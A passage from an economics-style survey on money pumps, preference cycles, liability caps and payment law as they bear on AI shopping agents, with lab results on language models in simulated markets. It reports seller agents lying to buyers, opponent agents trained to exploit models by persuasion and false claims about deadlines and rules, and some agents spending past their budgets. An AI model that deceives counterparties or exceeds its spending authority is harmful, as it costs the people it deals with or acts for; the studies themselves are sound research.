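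Each day, the consumer cares twice as much about that day's food as about food on any later day. On day 1 she therefore wants to eat equal amounts on days 2 and 3, and wrongly expects to still want this on day 2. But on day 2 she wants to eat more that day and leave less for day 3.

| | With a monopolist each day | With competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Food at the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
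| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

An inconsistent agent who trades with a monopolist ends up with less food on every day, because the monopolist makes each offer just good enough for her to accept. An agent who is just as inconsistent but trades with competing sellers can exchange one day's food for another's at an even rate, so her second trade undoes the first and she loses nothing.

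As Laibson and Yariv point out, the absence of money pumps in a competitive market therefore does not show that the buyers are consistent. An earlier version of their 2007 paper adds that when trading is costly, sequences of trades that guarantee a loss are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. The consumer in the example misjudges hers. If each of her trades cost 0.01 units of food, she would lose 0.02 units by changing her mind, even though nobody had set out to exploit her.

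Competition doesn't prevent other bad outcomes. Suppose the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, and free trade leads her to consume 3, 2 and 1. By her preferences on each day, she would have done better not to trade. But she still has 6 units in total, so a process that removed only people who lost wealth would not remove her.

Sellers can also profit from costs that buyers overlook, even when they compete. Laibson describes a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. In a model he developed with Gabaix, sellers charge little for the main product and a lot for extras. Customers who know about the extras avoid them and still get the low price, so a seller with honest pricing can't win them over. A shopping agent that compares only printer prices could therefore waste its owner's money in a competitive market, even if no one runs a money pump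 on it.

### From wrong beliefs to preference cycles

Most of these survival theorems concern traders who have wrong beliefs but maximise expected utility, which an agent with a preference cycle cannot do. Economists usually define an equilibrium as a set of prices at which everybody makes their best choice and supply equals demand. That definition doesn't work for an agent with no best choice, such as one that prefers headphones A to B, B to C and C to A when all three cost the same.

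Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences change over time, correct foresight can be incompatible with market-clearing prices. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* cites their work as showing that an equilibrium can fail to exist when preferences between times are not transitive. It also offers a condition that prevents money pumps without Laibson and Yariv's assumption that preferences are separable over time. Under this condition, a consumer whose tastes change must still behave in the market like a consistent consumer.

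Some of the wealth calculations apply whatever an agent's preferences are, because the formula that Easley and colleagues use compares only how agents divide their money. Suppose an agent puts 60% of its wealth on heads when the seller lists heads first, and 60% on tails when the seller lists tails first. On average it bets evenly, but each toss still multiplies its wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. Its wealth halves about every 34 tosses, as does that of the agent that always favours heads. Inconsistent behaviour can therefore lead to the same decline as a wrong belief, and a limit on stakes slows both equally.

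### From traders' wealth to owners' choices

The other gap is harder to close with these models, because an owner usually replaces a shopping agent long before its losses have exhausted anyone's wealth. Easley and colleagues describe a trading program that makes a comparable choice. It follows one strategy while calculating what a second would have earned, and switches permanently to the second if the first falls too far behind. The program has to tolerate some shortfall, because even a good strategy can fall behind by chance, and the amount it tolerates grows roughly with the square root of time.

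An owner could compare two shopping services in the same way. Suppose the owner switches once the current agent has cost at least $20 × √*t* more than the alternative after *t* months. An agent that wastes $10 a month would reach that threshold after 4 months, and one that wastes $2 a month would reach it after 100 months. A monthly cap can delay the switch for years, but a steady loss eventually reaches the threshold. If a cap on the total stopped the $10 agent after it had wasted $30, the owner would never switch.

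A developer can average results over many customers. If there are 10,000 customers and their luck is independent, the average has a hundredth of the random variation of a single customer's result, so the developer could use a threshold of $0.20 × √*t* per customer. Even the agent that wastes $2 a month would exceed this in the first month. The developer could also detect the other agent's flaw despite the $30 cap, provided the developer knew what a better agent would have bought.

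## Models of limited liability and the incentive to take care

A developer's incentive to fix an agent that wastes money depends on who bears the loss. A spending cap limits the loss itself, so an agent with a $1,000 budget can't waste $10,000. A liability cap limits how much of a loss one party must pay. If an agent wastes $10,000 and its provider owes at most $1,000, the customer, a bank or a shop has to bear the other $9,000.

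### One decision under two caps

Suppose a provider can test an agent for $300 before a customer uses it to place a large order. The test cuts the chance of a $10,000 mistake from 10% to 5%. This saves $500 on average, so the test is worth its price.

| Cap | Loss from a mistake | Provider pays | Provider's average saving from the test | Everyone's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $500 |
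| Spending cap of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Liability cap of $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $50 | $500 |

The provider skips the test under either cap because it won't pay $300 to save $50. That is the right decision under the spending cap, since a mistake can no longer do enough harm to justify the test. Under the liability cap, skipping the test saves the provider money only because other people bear most of the loss.

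A spending cap removes most of anyone's reason to improve the agent, but under a liability cap, the people who would bear the other $9,000 could save $450 on average if the provider ran the test. They would therefore pay the $300 for it themselves if they could be sure that the provider would do it properly.

A spending limit can turn into a liability cap when enforcement fails. In the earlier example, a wallet confuses cents with dollars and lets an agent spend $100,000 on a $1,000 budget. If the user is legally liable only for the $1,000 they authorized, someone else must bear the other $99,000.

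### The judgment-proof problem

A person is "judgment proof" if they can't pay everything a court might order them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects safety. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *ℓ* is the harm it does. The best level of care for society minimises

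*x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*

An injurer with assets *y* smaller than *ℓ*, who cares only about average costs, instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

In the testing example, the provider runs the test only if 5% of what it stands to lose is more than $300, so it must have more than $6,000 at stake.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a party pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take proper care, so running the test would remove the provider's liability entirely. The provider then compares the $300 cost with 10% of what it could lose, and having $3,000 at stake is enough to justify the test. Shavell finds in general that the problem is less severe under negligence. For AI agents, though, a court applying a negligence rule would have to decide how much testing was enough and whether the provider did it.

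A liability cap can also keep a harmful service on the market. Suppose the provider earns $400 from each order. It skips the test, pays an average of $100 for mistakes and keeps $300, while other people lose an average of $900. Even with the test, testing and mistakes would cost $800 per order, twice what the provider earns, so it would be better not to offer the service.

*A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that under strict liability, some risk-averse people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause will spend more on care than some who can. A small company whose owner would lose everything in a lawsuit might therefore test its agent more thoroughly than a large company would.

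### Gambling with other people's money

A liability cap can also make bad gambles attractive. Suppose a company with $1,000 to lose runs a trading agent. It can make a safe profit of $100, or enter a trade that is equally likely to gain $2,000 or lose $4,000. The trade loses $1,000 on average, but the company pays only the first $1,000 of any loss. Its own average result is therefore

½ × $2,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $500

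The company prefers the trade to the safe profit, and its creditors lose $1,500 on average.

A spending cap that limits the stake has no such effect. If the agent can put at most $1,000 at risk, the trade shrinks to a quarter of its size and either gains $500 or loses $1,000. On average it loses $250, so the company takes the safe profit.

Jensen and Meckling described this problem in 1976 for firms with debt, whose shareholders keep the gains from a risky project but can leave lenders with part of the losses. Stiglitz and Weiss applied similar reasoning to bank loans in 1981. A bank that raises its interest rate can drive away cautious borrowers and push the rest towards riskier projects, so it may do better to refuse some loans than to charge more for them.

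Gollier, Koehl and Rochet show in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* that even a risk-averse firm always invests more in a risky project under limited liability than if it had to pay all its losses. If the firm's value is below a certain level, it will "bet for resurrection" by investing as much as it can. A start-up that is about to run out of money has a similar reason to release an agent before testing it, since a success might save the company and a failure would add little to what it was already going to lose.

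There is some evidence that people and firms behave this way. In an experiment reported in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2019), people invested more when their liability was limited. Motivated beliefs, which people adopt because they are convenient, explained more than a third of the increase. Some participants apparently became more optimistic about an investment when they stood to lose less from it. A provider's staff might likewise come to believe that an agent is safer than it is, without intending to pass losses to customers.

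Ringleb and Wiggins found in 1990 that large companies tended to leave hazardous production to small ones with few assets. *Risk Taking Incentives and the Great Financial Crisis* attributes excessive risk-taking by banks to heavy borrowing together with limited liability, and recommends deferring bankers' pay. Its explanation is plausible but harder to test, because banks that borrow heavily may also have a different appetite for risk.

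An agent's provider can face this incentive even if it has no debts. If it takes 20% of trading profits and no share of losses, it earns $20 from the safe option above and $200 on average from the gamble. A spending cap would reduce the $200 to $50, which is still more than $20.

### Who pays under US law

When a shopping agent makes a bad purchase, the user, the card issuer, the merchant or the agent's provider could bear the loss. In the United States, who bears it depends partly on how the agent paid.

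Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. It caps the consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if they report the problem within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if they report it within 60 days, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

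These caps probably don't apply when an agent that the user authorised exceeds its instructions. Under the regulation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (*§ 1005.2 Definitions*), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. Under the official comments, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable for the transfers" if that person exceeds their authority. The consumer can end this liability for future payments by telling the bank that the person no longer has permission.

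It is less clear how this rule applies to software. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. One reading is that the user gave the card details to the company that provides the agent. Another is that the agent is just a tool, so the user made the payment. Under either reading, the user would generally bear the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, also concludes that the law presumes such a transfer is authorised even if the agent did something the consumer didn't intend.

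Consumers have more protection if a criminal obtains their account details. Transfers made with stolen login credentials count as unauthorised, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021). The normal liability caps therefore seem to apply if an attacker tricks an agent into revealing a card number and then uses it. It is uncertain whether they also apply if the attacker tricks the agent into making the payment itself. The Consumer Bankers Association lists payments by a compromised agent as an open question.

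Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including an "incorrect" transfer. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks could end up covering agents' mistakes without having planned to. A claim under this rule seems more likely to succeed for a payment of the wrong amount than for the purchase of the wrong headphones, where the bank transferred exactly what the agent requested.

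Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin considers this standard broad enough that it arguably covers an agent acting outside its instructions, but notes that cardholders also have a legal right to dispute purchases of goods.

| What went wrong | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
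|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its instructions but chose badly | User pays | User pays, unless they have grounds to dispute the purchase |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | User probably pays | Depends on whether the agent had apparent authority |
| A thief used stolen card details | Bank pays above the user's cap | Issuer pays above $50 |
| Hidden instructions made the agent pay | Unsettled | Unsettled |

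Most losses from a preference cycle belong in the first row. The agent is allowed to buy headphones and buys them, so the user has no unauthorised payment to report, however often the agent's preference changes.

The major card networks go further than the law and don't charge cardholders for unauthorised transactions at all, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. They also offer chargebacks, which can take a payment back from the merchant. But zero liability still depends on whether the payment was authorised. A digital currency payment method may not have these protections, and an agent looking for the lowest fee might choose that method anyway.

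Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many users would pursue small claims against a provider, because legal costs are high and most providers' contracts prevent customers from suing as a group. A provider with ample money can therefore behave as if it were judgment proof. Suppose an agent's flaw costs 100,000 customers $40 each, or $4 million in total, and a repair costs $500,000. If only 2% of customers claim successfully, the provider pays $80,000 and has little reason to fix the flaw.

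### The European rules

In the European Union, the main rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their payment provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss if somebody misused a lost or stolen card, but can be liable for all of it if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent.

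If a user validly authorises an agent to spend up to €200 on shoes, a €199 payment for an ugly pair is presumably authorised. A €900 payment exceeds what the user agreed to, so the user has a better argument for a refund than under Regulation E's comment about relatives and co-workers. The bank could reply that the payment went through in the agreed form, or that the user was grossly negligent in sharing their login details. PSD2 doesn't discuss AI agents, so courts or regulators would have to decide between these arguments.

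PSD2 also generally requires a customer to authenticate an online payment for a specific amount and payee. When an agent shops while its owner is asleep, the amount and payee may not be settled until checkout. Exemptions exist for some recurring and small payments, but they were not designed for an agent that can choose any shop within a budget.

PSD2 also requires a licensed firm that initiates payments from customers' bank accounts to compensate the bank for unauthorised payments for which the firm is responsible. An agent provider with such a licence would therefore have a direct reason to prevent unauthorised payments, though not to improve the choices the agent makes within its authority.

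### What officials and the industry have proposed

Regulators have mostly described the problem without saying who should pay. In September 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller distinguished agents that help people search from agents that also buy on their behalf. He named liability for incorrect purchases as an open question, according to Webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission signalled the same month that existing law applies to agents. Chargeflow nevertheless thinks that no US, EU or UK law in force settles whether an agent's overspending is unauthorised. No rule mentions such agents, but Regulation E's wording favours the banks more strongly than Chargeflow's view suggests.

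Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster asking whether the law is ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. A proposed amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would extend the law behind Regulation E to fraudulently induced transfers and divide liability among the institutions involved. The amendment might help users whose agents fall for scams, if deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its user.

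The Consumer Bankers Association expects little federal action soon and suggests private network rules that would bind banks, merchants and developers. Its members would pay many of the claims if the law treated agents' mistakes as unauthorised transactions, so they have an interest in sharing the cost with developers. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney also favours putting losses on AI providers when their software exceeds its instructions.

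### When the payer can restore the pressure

An agent can still be under pressure to take care when someone else bears the loss. A bank that keeps refunding one agent's purchases could charge the agent's provider a fee, refuse the agent's payments or require better testing. Whether this works depends mainly on what the bank can observe and whom it can charge.

Shavell's analysis of liability insurance shows that insurance can preserve the incentive to take care when the premium depends on the care taken. Suppose the provider in the testing example must insure against the full $10,000 loss. If the insurer can check whether the provider ran the test, a fair premium is $500 with the test and $1,000 without it. The provider then spends $300 on the test to save $500 in premiums, as it would if it had to pay for every mistake itself.

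If the insurer can't check whether the provider runs the test, the premium is the same either way, so the provider skips it. The insurer expects this and charges $1,000. Compulsory insurance can then reduce care. An uninsured provider with $8,000 to lose would have run the test, because it would have saved $400 on average.

Providers with little to lose usually won't buy full insurance voluntarily. One with $1,000 at stake loses only $100 on average if it skips the test, so even a $500 premium would cost it more than going uninsured. Somebody therefore has to require the insurance or move the liability to a party that can pay. Shavell notes that extending liability to others reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer. An agent's provider can retrain the model, which a bank or shop cannot do.

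A bank may currently know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS. Signed mandates could provide evidence of that authorisation in a dispute. Card networks are also developing ways to register agents, according to Webindia123's report on Waller's speech. Registration would let a bank compare one agent's record with another's.

Banks are better placed than users to spot a bad agent because, like developers, they can average over many customers. But banks still depend on users to notice and report the agent's mistakes.

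The bank also has to charge the right party. If an agent wastes $10 of a bank's money each month for each customer who uses it, charging the provider $10 per customer gives it a reason to improve the agent. With 10,000 customers, the provider pays $100,000 a month, so a $500,000 repair pays for itself in five months. But if the bank spreads the cost over 100 cardholders for every one who uses the agent, each pays $0.10 more a month, and neither the provider nor the user saves anything noticeable by changing what they do.

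If a bank can't tell good agents from bad ones and charges them all a higher fee, careful providers may leave the market while careless ones stay, for the reason Stiglitz and Weiss gave. Refusing some agents might work better. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) describes a related problem with rare, serious accidents. A firm is hard to motivate to prevent them if nobody can observe how hard it tries and it can't pay their full cost. An agent that works well for years and then empties an account would present this problem, because the bank could learn little about the risk from the agent's earlier record.

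Even a well-informed payer may prefer a cheaper remedy to improving the agent. Shavell notes that insurers can verify some safety devices at low cost but find it harder to monitor behaviour. A budget cap is like such a device because an insurer can check that a wallet enforces it without understanding how the agent chooses. If lowering the cap from $50 to $20 prevents most claims, the insurer will probably ask for that before it asks anyone to remove the agent's preference cycle.

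Users face a similar choice when they bear the loss themselves. Someone who pays with a debit card can't retrain the agent but can lower its budget in seconds. If a bank refunded every bad purchase, the same person would have less reason to keep the budget low, and the bank would have more reason to require a low one.

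## Laboratory tests of inconsistent choice and of exploitation in simulated markets

The earlier calculations show how much a money pump could take from an agent with a preference cycle, but not how often AI agents have such cycles or whether anyone could exploit them for money. To help answer these questions, some researchers give language models many choices and check the answers for cycles. Others place agents in simulated markets with opponents who try to profit from them. Agents can also lose money in these markets because they believed something false or misread the rules, so a loss is evidence of a money pump only if inconsistent preferences caused it.

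### How purchases reveal a cycle

Economists can look for cycles in a shopper's receipts without asking what the shopper prefers. Suppose the shopper buys coffee and tea in each of two months, and the prices differ between them. Basket 1 has four bags of coffee and three boxes of tea, and basket 2 has three bags of coffee and four boxes of tea.

| | Coffee | Tea | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Shopper buys |
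|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $8 | $6 | $50 | $48 | Basket 1 |
| February | $6 | $8 | $48 | $50 | Basket 2 |

In January the shopper bought basket 1 but could have bought basket 2 and kept $2, which reveals a preference for basket 1. In February the shopper paid $50 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost $48, which reveals the opposite preference. A cycle can also be longer, with a first basket chosen over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. A record of purchases with no cycle of any length satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

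The money pump index measures how serious a cycle is. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $48 and sell it to the shopper in the month when they pay $50 for it. The trader would make $4 for every $100 the shopper spends. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define the index for a cycle of *n* purchases as

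MPI = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> · (*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x*<sub>k+1</sub>) ÷ Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> · *x*<sub>k</sub>

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the list of prices at purchase *k*, *x*<sub>k</sub> is the basket bought, and the first basket counts as the one after the last. In the example, the index is ($2 + $2) ÷ ($50 + $50), or 4%.

The shopper wastes this money even if no trader appears. They would have got the same groceries for $96 by buying basket 2 in January and basket 1 in February.

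### A human benchmark from supermarkets

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks. The records of 396 households contained at least one cycle. The index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month.

Twenty-six periods allow about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> possible cycles, too many to check one by one, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, used sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, and the result hardly changed. Among households with a cycle, the mean index was 6.1% and the median was 5.5%, while the least consistent household's index was 27.8%.

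At 6%, a shopper who puts a $1,000 budget through such a cycle loses $60. The median household would lose $55 and the least consistent one $278. These losses are much smaller than the budget because most of the money still buys food. In the earlier headphone example, repeated $1 exchange fees could use up the whole $1,000.

Even the 6% may overstate the inconsistency, because Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not every coupon a household could have used. When they allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the cycles was large enough to rule out a perfectly consistent shopper.

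They also simulated households that divided their spending at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households produced a cycle. Some sets of prices and budgets therefore give even a random shopper few chances to be inconsistent, so a language model can pass such a test without having stable preferences. Other tests are harder to pass. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each made choices under 50 budgets, and only 20 were fully consistent.

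### Cycles in language models' choices

In 2023, researchers gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that the model's average consistency score exceeded 0.997 in every area, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. A score of 0.997 means that any cycles in the choices disappear if one ignores alternatives that would have saved the chooser less than 0.3% of the budget. But the experiment used only two goods per problem and relatively few budgets, so Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding.

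A high score of this kind doesn't guarantee a small money pump. The score depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct a case where the score is a perfect 1 but a trader could still take almost everything the chooser spends.

Tests from 2025 found few preference cycles in larger models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The chance of finding a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Meta's Llama models on choices between gambles. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, failed both of the paper's definitions of transitivity on the same problem.

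In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on a task closer to spending money, choosing between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected an investment that was worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how much a model valued an option.

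A seller controls the order in which offers appear, so it could use this weakness to run a money pump even on a model whose choices form no cycle when the order is fixed. Suppose an agent values two pairs of headphones about equally, but values whichever pair the shop lists first at $0.50 more. The shop could list B first and charge $0.40 to swap A for B, then list A first and charge $0.40 to swap back. The agent would not pay $1 for either swap. Buchanan and Foster found that the instability changed choices only when a model was close to indifferent, so such a pump would probably take little on each swap.

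The strongest evidence of cycles comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026). They asked seven models with freely available weights to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive half-lives. They repeated each comparison with four wordings and in both orders.

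Chawla and colleagues test for inconsistency that random variation around one ranking can't explain. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time if its choices come from a single ranking with independent noise. Choices broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The inconsistency remained statistically significant in all of them when the wording and order were held fixed.

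Many such violations give a seller nothing to exploit. If the model picks A over C 55% of the time, it breaks the rule but still usually prefers A. Some violations were full cycles, though. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain these patterns by supposing that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent. Under this explanation, the loss depends on how often the model switches. Similarly, the headphone agent's cycle in the opening section comes from combining separate rankings for sound, battery life and comfort.

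Suppose a shopping agent follows one of those three rankings at random, and a seller offers the usual swaps from A to C, C to B and B to A for $1 each. If the agent picks a ranking at the start and keeps it, it loses nothing, $1 or $2, depending on the ranking, because it stops swapping once it has the pair it ranks highest. If it picks a new ranking before every offer, it has a two-thirds chance of accepting each swap, and 100 offers cost it about $67. The experiments used comparisons between jokes and between moral dilemmas, with no money at stake, so they don't show whether a shopping agent would keep one ranking or keep changing it.

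Results also vary with how researchers set up the test. Andrews cites work from 2025 in which giving a model a role, such as "economist", made its choices less consistent, and work from 2026 in which extra reasoning made them more consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such findings depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that passed a test about investments will choose consistently when buying headphones.

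### Betting against a model's probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured a related fault, inconsistent probabilities. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various movements in a stock's price and calculated how many dollars a trader could be sure of making by betting at those odds. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance that one or the other would happen, although the first two add up to 78.33%.

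A trader could buy two tickets from the model for a total of $0.7833, one that pays $1 on the fall and one that pays $1 on the rise, and sell it a ticket that pays $1 on either for $0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps about 3.3 cents. Andrews and Sarkar divide this by the $3 of prizes involved to get a loss of 1.1%. By the same measure, the agent in the earlier example that overpays for two rain tickets loses 10%.

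Across the 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2, or from about $2 to $199 on bets with $1,000 of total prizes. Their forecast accuracy varied far less. An owner who checked only accuracy could therefore overlook large differences in how easily others could exploit different agents. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, which matters for an agent that reads web pages containing many such details.

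These losses come from inconsistent beliefs, so they are Dutch books rather than money pumps. They are hypothetical, because the models stated probabilities but never placed a bet. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so a model could not compare its answers. An agent that saw all three tickets together might notice the mistake.

### Training without waiting for losses

These tests could put pressure on models to be coherent even if no customer loses money. Andrews proposes that developers generate artificial choices, check a model's answers for inconsistencies and penalise those inconsistencies during training. Developers don't need to know the right answers, because they only compare the model's answers with one another. A spending cap doesn't weaken this pressure, because the training happens before the model has any money to spend.

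Training might also reduce inconsistency by accident. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to make accurate forecasts and its probabilities also became harder to exploit. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk with high precision, which suggests that developers can change a model's economic preferences deliberately.

It is less clear that developers will want to remove a cycle that costs customers almost nothing. If the test is cheap and automatic, though, they may run it anyway to make the model's answers more reliable, and shopping agents built on the same model would benefit.

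### Opponents that practise for profit

The largest losses in simulated markets come from opponents that learn what works. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had six models play bargaining, auction, trading and fundraising games against another AI agent. A program wrote many versions of that opponent's instructions, tested each against the model, kept the most profitable ones and varied them again. The program was given only the profit from each round, not a list of known attacks.

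In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30. A deal creates 40 units of profit, and an even split gives each player a profit of 20. A player that refuses every offer gets zero. The table shows averages over 20 rounds.

| Model | Opponent's profit before practice | Opponent's profit after practice | Model's profit against the practised opponent | Model's profit with defensive rules |
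|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

All six models did about as well as their opponent at first. After the opponent had practised, every model lost money on average, even though it could have refused to deal. For GPT-5.2, the two players' average profits add up to 26 instead of 40. If both averages come from the same 20 rounds, GPT-5.2 refused to deal in about seven of them and lost about 20 units in each of the others.

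The opponents won through persuasion and false information. They invented deadlines and technical constraints, misstated how the game calculated profit, or claimed that the software penalised haggling. A model with coherent preferences could make the same mistakes if it believed these claims, so the losses are not evidence of a money pump.

The models wrote the defensive rules in the last column. Wang and colleagues showed each model its worst rounds, asked it to summarise its mistakes, and added the summary to its instructions. All six models then made a profit against the same opponent. Preliminary results against opponents that practised again were mostly good, although a few cases needed further rounds of defence. The repair cost little and needed no retraining, so a provider that noticed such losses could respond quickly.

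A guardrail could also prevent the negative results without analyzing the conversation. If a program rejected every deal that gave the agent less than its costs of 30, the worst result would be zero. A buyer's price ceiling also prevents losses if the owner sets it at what the product is worth to them. But it can't ensure a fair price below the ceiling, so the agent might still fail to earn any of the 20 units available to it.

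Spending limits such as budget caps don't stop an agent from selling too cheaply, because they apply only to payments the agent makes. In one example from the trading game, the opponent pressed a model to accept $18 for a day of computer time after the model had asked for $45.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

Agents can also lose money to sellers that have had no practice at exploiting them. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for services such as car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Half of the buyers' problems were small and half were large. A small repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a large repair cost 6 and fixed problems of either size. A buyer gained 10 from a working repair,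 or could stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

In one version of the market, buyers can check which repair they received but not which one they needed. The seller's profit on each repair then shows which one it has a reason to recommend. Suppose one seller charges 3 for a small repair and 7 for a large one, and earns 1 either way. It has no reason to lie. Another seller charges 3 and 6, and earns 1 on a small repair but nothing on a large one, so it earns the most by selling everyone the small one.

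The second seller looks cheaper but is worse for the buyer. Its small repair works half the time and leaves the buyer with 2, compared with an average of 5 from an honest repair. Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 buyers responded to price levels but not to the difference in profit margins, so sellers could exploit them.

A spending limit can make this mistake worse. A per-transaction limit of 6 would block the honest seller's large repair but allow everything the second seller offers. The buyer loses even without a preference cycle, because the second seller is dishonest and the buyer doesn't consider that seller's incentives.

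When agents traded only once, most markets broke down because buyers stayed away. The exceptions were markets where the rules forced sellers to fix the buyer's problem or where Erlei and Meub instructed sellers to care about total benefit. When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, falling prices drew most buyers in, but sellers with ordinary or selfish instructions continued to cheat. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had small and mixed effects on honesty and no consistent effect on how well the market worked.

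The buyers always had a record of their earlier purchases and payoffs, but their losses did not lead them to discipline the sellers. This is some evidence that seeing their losses is not enough to make agents correct themselves. The rule that forced the sellers, who had caused the losses, to fix the problem was far more effective.

### Misread rules and misused budgets

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. On items worth up to $49, all four models bid too little on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B.

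The loss here is a missed bargain. If an item is worth $30 and the highest rival bid is $27, an agent that bids $25 loses the auction and misses a $3 gain. The mistake comes from misunderstanding the rules, and no spending limit could prevent it because the agent pays nothing.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the format so that the price rose step by step and the agent decided at each step whether to stay in. Gemma's average shortfall dropped to $0.30, although the rules for winning and paying were in effect the same. Explaining the possible outcomes also improved the bids in the original format, but the agents' short written plans showed no matching improvement in strategic understanding. A person who approves purchases by reading an agent's explanation may therefore learn little about the quality of the choice.

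*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) examined how agents respond to a budget when they have to pay for information. In one set of 72 tasks, cheap sources were enough to answer each question. The table shows the average amount each agent spent, in the benchmark's units.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

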